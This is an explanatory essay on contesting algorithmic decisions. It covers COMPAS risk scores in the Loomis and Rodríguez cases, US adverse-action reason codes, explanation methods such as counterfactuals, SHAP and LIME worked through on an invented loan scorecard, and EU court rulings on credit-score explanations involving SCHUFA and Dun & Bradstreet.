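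A court could close the gap by requiring a higher score before it flags anyone in the group with the higher base rate. It would then miss more reoffenders in that group, and a flag would normally mean a higher risk there than in the other group. It would also have to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

The base rates are open to doubt because they count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups does not predict crime equally well. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score, on which minorities scored higher. Northpointe's defence treats arrests as an accurate measure of crime. It fairly answers the charge that a flag is less predictive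 for a Black defendant, but it doesn't help the 805 Black defendants who were flagged and not arrested again.

### What outsiders could infer without the formula

ProPublica based a second claim on a statistical model. Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate and had longer records, so the reporters used the model to compare people who were alike in age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were then 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and doesn't go on to reoffend. Calculated from the published coefficients, his chance of a medium or high score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

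Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker criticised this inference in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). Northpointe's guide for practitioners implied that each additional year of age changed the raw score by the same amount. In the Florida data, Rudin and colleagues found that the effect of a year varied with age. Northpointe's reply suggested they could be right. ProPublica's model had divided defendants into three age bands, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If Black defendants within a band were younger on average, part of the effect of age would appear in the model as an effect of race.

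This weakens the 45% figure considerably. It does not affect the error rates, which come from counting flags and arrests, whatever formula produced the flags. Anyone with outcome records can show that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. Saying whether race, age or something else produced those wrong flags requires assumptions about the formula that only the company can confirm.

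To test whether the formula was worth protecting, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). These people read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did. So did a simple model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

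Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study had no independent validation sample and had wrongly described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. Most of the 137 concern defendants' needs, and the risk score does not use them. The correction about inputs is fair, but it helps the critics, because a court could print a score with few inputs on a single page. An earlier study of parolees had found that four facts, namely sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests, predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If a public formula is about as accurate, a court that switches to one loses little and gains a score that the defendant can recalculate.

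### What Eric Loomis asked for

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three risk scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge named them among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

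Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and argued that judges should never consider the COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three grounds: he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was secret, using it meant judging him by the behaviour of a group, and it took account of his sex.

On the first ground, the court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge had seen. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could have disputed any of them. He could also have argued that other facts about him showed the score was wrong. This reply addresses mistakes in the inputs, but it does not help a defendant whose answers are all correct and who suspects that the formula gives one of them too much weight. Wisconsin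 had not tested COMPAS on its own population, and studies elsewhere conflicted. In 2007, researchers in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A later California study concluded that it was reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the usual standard.

On the second ground, the court accepted that the score describes groups but held that a judge could still use it as one piece of information among others. The parties also disagreed about how the software used sex. Loomis believed that the formula counted being male against him, while the state believed that the software used the same formula for everyone and then ranked men against men and women against women. Because the formula was secret, neither could prove it. The court held that taking account of sex made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex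 in sentencing. ProPublica's figures suggest that the truth was more complicated, at least in Florida, where women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score, and women with high scores reoffended less often than men with high scores (47.5% against 61.2%).

Loomis lost. In place of the ban he wanted, the court limited how judges could use the score. It may not decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges have to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning:

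- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Wisconsin has not completed a validation on its own population, and such tools need regular adjustment as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

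These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to work out how much to adjust it. A judge who reads that the score may overstate the risk of minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 5, or to leave it unchanged. The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said afterwards that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Supreme Court accepted this. A defendant can hardly disprove such a statement. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

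The judges who set these rules did not know how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers for an explanation and had received few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the history and accuracy of its product. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they considered it. In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

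Courts could have let defendants' experts examine the formula without making it public. In civil lawsuits, judges often order a company to show its secrets to the other side's experts, who face penalties if they leak them. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the defence lawyer Rebecca Wexler, argues for the same practice in criminal cases, with examples from DNA analysis software. The maker of one such program, STRmix, lets defendants examine its code on these terms and reported a 54% share of the American market. New York City's medical examiner fought to keep the code of its own program secret. When a federal judge ordered the office to show it to one defendant, his experts found an undisclosed function that was likely to help the prosecution.

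### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

In January 2017 Wexler received a letter from Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York. At 16 he had taken part in an armed robbery in which an employee of a car dealership died, and a court had convicted him of murder. In the 26 years since, he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, taken college courses and gone a decade without breaking a prison rule. In July 2016 the parole board denied him release, citing his high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct.

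Rodríguez could see his completed questionnaire. The evaluator had ticked "yes" for question 19, on whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The official disciplinary record was a separate input, so this question called for an opinion, and evaluators answered it inconsistently. Some men who had been violent within the past two years had been given a "no" and had low scores.

In its answer to Loomis, the Wisconsin court assumed that a defendant could protect himself by checking the inputs. Rodríguez checked his and found a mistake in question 19, but he could not tell the board how it had affected his score because he didn't know the weights, as Wexler explained in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. No one outside the company could rule out that the question counted for almost nothing.

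Rodríguez worked around this by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19, which convinced him that this answer made the difference. Then an evaluator reassessed another prisoner, changing only that answer from "yes" to "no", and the man's score fell from 8 to 1. This is good evidence that the question could greatly affect a score, but it doesn't show how much it affected Rodríguez's, since an answer's effect may depend on the rest of the form. An official with access to the software could have found out by changing his answer and running it again, without revealing any weights.

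In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator wrote to him that the answer should change and that the board should not see the original assessment again. No new assessment followed. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but the prison still did not correct the score.

Even a correct score might not have freed him. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 New York parole hearings, all of which ended in refusal, and found that in 85% of them the prisoner had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative, but it shows that the board often refused people whom the software rated as low risk.

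Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017 with the same high score for misconduct. He told the commissioners that the score did not describe who he was. They questioned him at length about the robbery, and then one of them said that he had been 16 at the time and was still young enough to rebuild his life. The board granted him parole.

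## How explanations of a refused loan are computed, and what they can prove

Glenn Rodríguez could see the answer to question 19 but not what it did to his score. An American who is refused a loan is somewhat better off, because the lender has to give reasons. What those reasons are worth depends on how the lender works them out, which is easiest to follow with an invented scorecard small enough to check by hand:

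score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands − 60 × missed payments − 2 × percentage of card limit used

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 400. One applicant earns $40,000, has one missed payment on record and uses 30% of her credit card limit. She scores 300 + 160 − 60 − 60 = 340, so the lender refuses her.

### The reasons American lenders must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply with it. A lender that refuses an application has 30 days to send a notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant she can ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" or a reference to its internal standards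 as a reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official commentary on the regulation that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Our applicant could receive a notice that reads "missed payments; income" and never learn that she was 60 points short.

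Lenders usually pick such phrases from a standard list of reason codes. To choose them, a lender can calculate how many points the applicant lost on each feature, but it has to decide what to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant earns $45,000, has 0.2 missed payments and uses 40% of the card limit. Applicants who narrowly pass earn $52,000 on average, with 0.4 missed payments and 40% of the limit used. The best values on record are an income of $100,000, no missed payments and 0% of the limit used.

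| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | −20 | −48 | +20 |
| Applicants who narrowly pass | −48 | −36 | +20 |
| Best values on record | −240 | −60 | −60 |

Missed payments are the main reason under the first comparison, and income is the main one under the other two. Card use is a reason only under the third. All three sets of figures are correct. A lender could list all three features, but if there were 30 features and room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison would determine which reasons the applicant is given.

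The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender had to give its reasons for refusing a loan even if its model was too complex for the lender to know them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form that did not match its actual reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, and the bureau did not dispute the documents' content in its withdrawal notice.

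The duty still applies because it comes from the law and the regulation. As of August 2026, ticking the closest reason was still not enough under the commentary on the sample forms. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* mentions a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026 that restates the duty for complex algorithms, but this may be a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular, which has the same content.

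Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them about the statement of reasons. The most important removes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice for its unequal effects on different groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes in October. A refused applicant still has a right to reasons, but unless the lawsuit succeeds, an auditor who finds that a scorecard refuses one group far more often has lost a legal use for that finding.

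### Three ways to reach 400

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have reversed the decision. She needs 60 more points, and any of these changes would have supplied them:

- an income of $55,000: 300 + 220 − 60 − 60 = 400
- no missed payment: 300 + 160 − 0 − 60 = 400
- no card use: 300 + 160 − 60 − 0 = 400

Mixtures work too. An income of $45,000 with card use of 10% also gives 400.

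The lender's software usually chooses among them by looking for the smallest change. Dollars of income and percentage points of card use have no common unit, so the software first divides each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. Suppose card use typically varies by 25 points and missed payments by 0.5. Paying off the card, which lowers card use by 30 points, is then a change of 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 units, and removing the missed payment is a change of 2. If incomes typically vary by $20,000, a $15,000 raise is only 0.75 units, and the software recommends earning more. If they vary by $10,000, the raise is 1.5 units, and it recommends paying off the card.

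None of this measures how hard a change would be for the applicant. She might pay off her card within months, but a 38% raise may be out of reach, and she cannot undo a missed payment. The changes can also interfere with each other. If she takes a job at $55,000 in a more expensive city and her card use rises to 40%, she scores 380 and the lender refuses her again.

The missed payment is useless as advice, but if she never missed one, it is what she most needs to hear about. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant who wants to contest a decision should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, however large the change. Their example is Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The software may measure the extra year as the smaller change, but the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for a complaint.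 A lender that sends only one counterfactual has little reason to send the one that invites a dispute. Counterfactual explanations have nevertheless gained official support, and the EU's highest court has suggested them for credit decisions.

### Dividing the shortfall among the features

Feature attribution compares an applicant's score with a typical score and assigns each feature a share of the difference. The best-known rule for setting the shares comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a team's winnings among its members.

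The average applicant, with $45,000, 0.2 missed payments and 40% card use, scores 300 + 180 − 12 − 80 = 388. Our applicant's 340 is 48 points lower. On a scorecard that only adds and subtracts, each feature's Shapley share is its weight times her distance from the average:

- income: 4 × (40 − 45) = −20
- missed payments: −60 × (1 − 0.2) = −48
- card use: −2 × (30 − 40) = +20

The shares add up to −48, and each matches the points lost against the average applicant, so one kind of reason code is already a Shapley attribution.

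The attribution counts her card use in her favour because she uses less of her limit than most people, yet the counterfactual shows that paying off the card would reverse the refusal. Both are true because the attribution compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the cut-off. An applicant who is given only the attribution will probably see no reason to reduce her card use, though that may be the easiest change for her to make.

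The shares also depend on who else applies. If the lender starts to attract people who use 20% of their limits, the share for her card use becomes −20, although nothing about her or the scorecard has changed.

### When the model is not a simple sum

Many lenders' models contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose our lender deducts another 30 points from anyone who has missed a payment and also earns less than $42,000. The applicant now scores 310. We compare her with someone who earns $45,000, has never missed a payment, uses 40% of the card limit and scores 400. If we first lower that person's income to $40,000 and then add the missed payment, the missed payment triggers the deduction, whereas in the opposite order the lower income triggers it. Shapley's rule averages over all possible orders, so it assigns 15 of the 30 points to income and 15 to missed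 payments. The shares become −35 for income, −75 for missed payments and +20 for card use, a total of −90.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule to machine-learning models. It usually compares the applicant with many other people and averages the results. Each comparison uses combinations of her values for some features and another person's values for the rest. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, so the software tries a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. Some combinations describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's score for such a person may mean very little.

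LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, approximates the model with a weighted sum. It generates applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on them, and fits the sum to the resulting scores, counting the closest ones more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For our original scorecard, LIME would recover the true weights of 4, −60 and −2.

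LIME does less well with the extra deduction. An applicant with a missed payment gains 4 points for each additional thousand dollars of income and a single jump of 30 on reaching $42,000, but LIME has to describe this with one straight line. If it samples incomes evenly between $35,000 and $45,000, keeps the missed payment and weights all the scores equally, the line rises by about 7.8 points per thousand dollars. With incomes between $30,000 and $50,000, it rises by about 6.2. Neither number appears in the scorecard, and the applicant cannot tell which range the lender chose.

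Anchors, a later method by the same three researchers, looks for a few conditions that are enough to settle the decision. "Income of $40,000 or less and at least one missed payment" is a nearly perfect anchor on the original scorecard. The only people who meet both conditions and still pass earn exactly $40,000, have exactly one missed payment and do not use their card at all. The applicant can learn from the anchor that while both conditions hold, nothing short of paying off her card completely will help.

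An operator can make any of these explanations misleading even if every statement in it is true. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking".

### What a strange explanation proves

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe an explanation that looks like proof of a mistake. They trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 800 German loans. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, meaning that a larger request counted in favour of approval. This looks like a mistake because it is hard to see why a bank should trust someone more for wanting to borrow more.

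Freiesleben and colleagues separate three things: whether the applicant would in fact repay, whether people with the applicant's features repay often enough to meet the lender's own standard, and what the model estimates. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and people like the applicant really repay 93% of the time. If the model estimates 85%, a refusal based on that estimate is wrong by the lender's own standard. That would be a strong ground for reversal, even if the applicant later defaulted, because the standard allows for one default in ten.

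A strange explanation does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and its model doubles every chance below 50%. Someone with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while someone with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The refused person, shown this counterfactual, may fairly object that two such similar people should get the same answer, but the model's mistake was to approve the other person, whose true chance was also below 50%. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, if similar people ought to be treated alike, a nearby counterfactual shows that the model decides wrongly about the refused person or someone similar.

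LIME proves less. If the fitted line matches the model closely enough, a weight that points the wrong way, like the one on the loan amount, can show that the model's estimates are off. But the decisions may all be right. For example, a model might estimate an 80% chance of repayment for someone whose true chance is 60%, and a 90% chance for someone whose true chance is 55%. It ranks the two people in the wrong order, but it is still right to approve both if a 55% chance is enough for a loan.

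Anchors have a similar limit. In the German data, a smaller tree refused everyone with a poor checking account who wanted to borrow for more than 31 months. Suppose we believe that good savings are enough to justify such a long loan. Ten people in the tree's training data met the conditions of both rules, so if our belief is right, the tree was wrong about them. The argument for this limit is weaker here than for the other methods, because an applicant who is one of the ten does have a case. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the refusal could still be right by using an example in which the person does not meet the conditions of the rule. But the applicant's case would depend on the rule about savings, which has to be proved separately, and the anchor adds little to it.

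These arguments also assume that the intuition is sound, which it often isn't. A lender may refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances because only the 18-year-old can legally sign. Very high incomes sometimes go with unstable self-employment.

The arguments so far concern what it takes to overturn a refusal. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, and the German applicant has plenty for that. A loan officer who learns that the bank would have approved a larger loan should at least look at the file.

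### Disagreement among equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that could justify reversing the decision itself. Their first candidate comes from the way lenders build models. Many choices along the way are matters of habit or chance, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices give different models that predict about equally well overall. They can still disagree about individuals. Here is a second scorecard:

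score = 462 + 2 × income in thousands − 20 × missed payments − 4 × percentage of card limit used

The average applicant also scores 388 on this scorecard. Our applicant scores 462 + 80 − 20 − 120 = 402 and gets the loan. People who miss payments also tend to run up high card balances, so a lender's records may not show clearly which of these behaviours leads to default, and the two scorecards could be equally accurate.

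Suppose the lender trains 20 such models and 7 of them approve her loan. If approval is the right decision, 13 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 7 are. Either way, a lender that picks one of the models at random has at least a 35% chance of picking one that gives the wrong decision in her case.

Before the lender drew a model that refuses her, the estimated chance of drawing one that approves her was 35%. That is not the chance that she should have had the loan. She can show that the refusal depended partly on arbitrary choices. With 13 models out of 20 against her, that seems a good reason for somebody to look at her application again, but a weak one for reversing the decision outright. With a sample of only 20, the true share of approving models could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 55%.

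If all 20 scores lie between 390 and 410, the models consistently rate her as borderline, but if the scores range from 300 to 480, the lender knows very little about her, and more information could change her assessment a great deal. A lender that reversed every refusal on which its models disagreed, but left its approvals alone, would in effect lower its cut-off.

Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to tell applicants how far the models disagreed in their case. They also want it to sample the models at random and independently of the applicant, since otherwise it could choose 20 that agree. The lender would have to train many models that meet the standard of the one it uses, which takes extra work, though not much for a scorecard with three features.

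### Wrong records and overlooked evidence

An applicant's case against a refusal is strongest when the lender relied on a wrong record. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name. With the record corrected, our applicant scores exactly 400, and the lender's own scorecard approves her. To keep refusing her, the lender would have to argue that its scorecard is wrong.

She has to find the mistake first. She would notice it from the reason code "missed payments", since she knows she has always paid. Other errors are harder to notice. If the lender had recorded her income as $40,000 instead of $55,000, the code "income" would look like a judgment that she earns too little. Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it includes that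 ratio and a threshold she already meets. They conclude that the bank should show applicants the data it holds and ask whether it is correct, which is cheaper and more reliable than any explanation.

In the United States, when a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Our applicant would then know where to look for her namesake's record. Her rights differ if the lender obtained the record in another way. In Colorado, a law that takes effect in January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

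The other ground is evidence that the model never considered. Our scorecard does not include savings. If the applicant has $50,000 in the bank, she may be a safe borrower even if her record is accurate and her score of 340 is correctly calculated. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that a belief should rest on all the available evidence, and they prove that an ideal model with more features makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model with fewer.

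A loan officer who reads a letter about an applicant's savings falls short of an ideal model. Nobody has calculated how many points $50,000 should be worth, so the applicant has to argue for a number and the officer has to judge the argument. Applicants also choose what they send, and they will mention savings but leave out a lawsuit. An officer who takes every letter at face value could make worse decisions than the scorecard, even though the extra facts are true. This ground is therefore most useful where the model is inaccurate or its estimate for the applicant is very uncertain, and Freiesleben and colleagues also emphasize these cases. It cannot help someone whose evidence all points to default but who would have repaid after winning the lottery.

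### Letting applicants query the model

When a lender explains a refusal, the lender chooses which question to answer. Huang and Grote would let affected people ask their own questions. An applicant could change some of the answers on her form a limited number of times and see what the model decides. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same. Our applicant would need only one query, with the missed payment removed, to learn that her namesake's missed payment had led to the refusal. Rodríguez had to wait for another prisoner's reassessment to learn something similar.

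People who suspect discrimination need more queries. A model might refuse a Black woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but approve her if both were. To rule this out, she has to test every combination of changes, which takes 3 queries for two characteristics, 7 for three and 31 for five. If the model has no field for race, the lender cannot answer a query about it, though the applicant could try a different postcode.

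Answering queries exposes the lender's model to copying. If each answer includes a score, four are enough to reconstruct our scorecard: 340 for the applicant as she is, 344 with another $1,000 of income, 400 without the missed payment and 342 with card use of 29%. If the answer is only "approved" or "refused", it takes six queries just to find the income she needs among the 64 whole thousands from $41,000 to $104,000. Models with hundreds of features are much harder to copy, but applicants can pool their answers, and a competitor can pose as an applicant. Huang and Grote also warn that queries can leak sensitive information. A cap on queries reduces both risks, but some applicants will run out before they find what they need.

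Applicants could also game the model. Our applicant could borrow from a relative to clear her card the day before she reapplies, then repay the relative the day after. She would score 400 without being a safer borrower. Huang and Grote expect people who are already well off to be better at this, which would widen existing inequalities. The risk applies mainly to hypothetical changes that a person could stage, not to corrections such as proof that a missed payment belongs to someone else. A lender would therefore lose little by letting applicants rerun the model freely with corrected, documented facts while limiting hypothetical questions.

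Many applicants won't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who knows every detail of her life but cannot tell the doctor which one explains her headache. They propose case workers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes. This would probably help applicants more than extra queries would, but it would also cost far more. Huang and Grote accept the higher cost but don't say how much would be too much.

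### Using a simple model from the start

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reanalysed ProPublica's COMPAS data, would avoid most of these difficulties by not using complicated models for such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself. She also disputed that complicated models are usually more accurate, arguing that a carefully built simple model often does as well when the data consist of meaningful features such as income and missed payments. The disagreement among equally good models supports her view, because if many different models fit the records about equally well, some of them may be simple enough to print in full.

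In a small illustration using the German loans, Freiesleben and colleagues tested a small decision tree, which uses at most three questions, and a large one, which uses up to 16, on 200 people, of whom 140 were good payers. The small tree classified 73% of the people correctly and the large one 68%, which is worse than approving everybody (70%). The small tree refused about 10 good payers and the large one about 37. But the small tree approved about 44 of the 60 bad payers, against 27 for the large one, so a cautious bank might not prefer the small tree. The large tree was meant to illustrate a model that fits its training data too closely, and a well-built complicated model would have been a harder test.

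A large lender may find that a complicated model is one percentage point more accurate than a simple one. On 100,000 applications, that is 1,000 more correct decisions, including some loans to people the simple model would have refused. The gain may or may not justify using an opaque model, but under Rudin's argument the lender must show that it exists. A simple model also considers fewer facts about each person, so more applicants will have relevant evidence that it overlooked, and the lender needs someone to hear them.

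If the lender publishes its scorecard, as Germany's main credit bureau has done with one of its own scores, our applicant doesn't need queries or LIME. She can remove the missed payment, add up the remaining points and see that she should have been given the loan.

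## The right to an explanation of a credit score in Austria and Germany

American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Refused applicants in the European Union rely mainly on data-protection law, which covers every kind of automated decision and is much less specific about what a lender or credit bureau must tell them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a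 human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. It appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed and that Article 15 entitled people only to a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person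 can do something with it, such as contest the decision.

On the narrow reading, the lender in the invented scorecard example would only have to tell the applicant that it considers income, missed payments and card use, which is true of every applicant. On the broad reading, it would have to tell her something about how her one missed payment affected her score.

### When a score counts as a decision

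SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, collects records of people's accounts, loans and unpaid bills, and sells banks, shops and phone companies an estimate of how likely each person is to pay. It makes the estimate by comparing a person's records with those of groups who had similar records in the past, according to Rijo (2026), *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

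For years, neither the banks nor SCHUFA had to explain why a customer was refused a loan. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks referred customers to SCHUFA, which sent them back, saying that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had decided. Both had a point, since the bank could not explain a number it had bought and SCHUFA had not refused anybody a loan.

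In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a loan applicant whom a lender had refused after SCHUFA gave them a poor score (C-634/21). The applicant had asked SCHUFA for an explanation and got the score and an outline of the method, but not the weights, which SCHUFA called a trade secret. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which doesn't have the information.

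The ruling also put SCHUFA's business in doubt. If a score is an automated decision, Article 22 forbids it unless an exception applies. PwC's *EuGH* (2023), written on the day of the ruling, summarised the ruling as allowing scoring only under certain conditions. German lawmakers responded with a new section of the data-protection act, which took effect in November 2026.

The more immediate difficulty for a refused customer was proving that the bank had drawn strongly on the score, because customers cannot see how a bank reaches its decisions.

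### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second ruling, C-203/22, came in February 2025 and concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. She asked the bureau how it had reached that result.

An Austrian court ruled in her favour, finding that the bureau had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. She still got no usable answer. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the bureau had already done enough. A Vienna court then had to decide whether the bureau had done enough, and asked the Court of Justice what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

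The Court of Justice answered that the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and in a form she can understand. The court tied this duty to Article 22, because people can't contest a decision or express their point of view if they don't know how it was made. The ruling largely settled the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, since a description that would fit any customer no longer satisfies the law.

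The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy the right to an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a bureau could instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

This standard suits a customer who reads the explanation without expert help. It suits her less well if a statistician is helping her, because the statistician could do far more with the formula than with a sentence about income. A customer may still be entitled to the formula even if it is not a sufficient explanation by itself, but courts have since tended to treat sufficiency and entitlement as the same question.

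Counterfactuals also have a weakness, because the bureau chooses which one to give. The applicant with the invented scorecard might get only one about her income. She would then have to find her namesake's missed payment in the copy of her data, which Article 15 also entitles her to.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company must give the information it considers secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. In Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges never saw how COMPAS weighs its factors.

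It is doubtful that the usual technical methods can produce the explanation the court described. Laura State and colleagues tested this in *The Explanation Dialogues* (2025), using a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to ask legal experts about explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They also saw that a company and its customer want different things from an explanation. The study was small and designed to collect the experts' reasoning, so it can't show how common these views are among lawyers. But if legal experts struggled with the explanations, a customer who was refused a phone contract would probably struggle too.

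### What SCHUFA has to explain

German courts had long sided with the credit bureau SCHUFA. In 2014 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), the Federal Court of Justice, ruled under the data-protection law of the time that the score formula, the weights and the make-up of the comparison groups were trade secrets, and that protecting them outweighed the customer's interest in transparency. According to Blasek (2025), outside experts did examine the method, and SCHUFA disclosed it to its supervisory authority. These checks are close to what de Laat recommended, but they gave customers who were refused credit nothing they could use.

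The BGH returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, in four nearly identical cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) sets out the facts of the leading case, I ZR 227/25. In October 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA listing every score it had sent to companies about him in the past twelve months. Each entry gave a probability that he would meet his obligations and rated several types of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". For enquiries from a single bank, the probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The letter gave no reason for the variation. It also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%.

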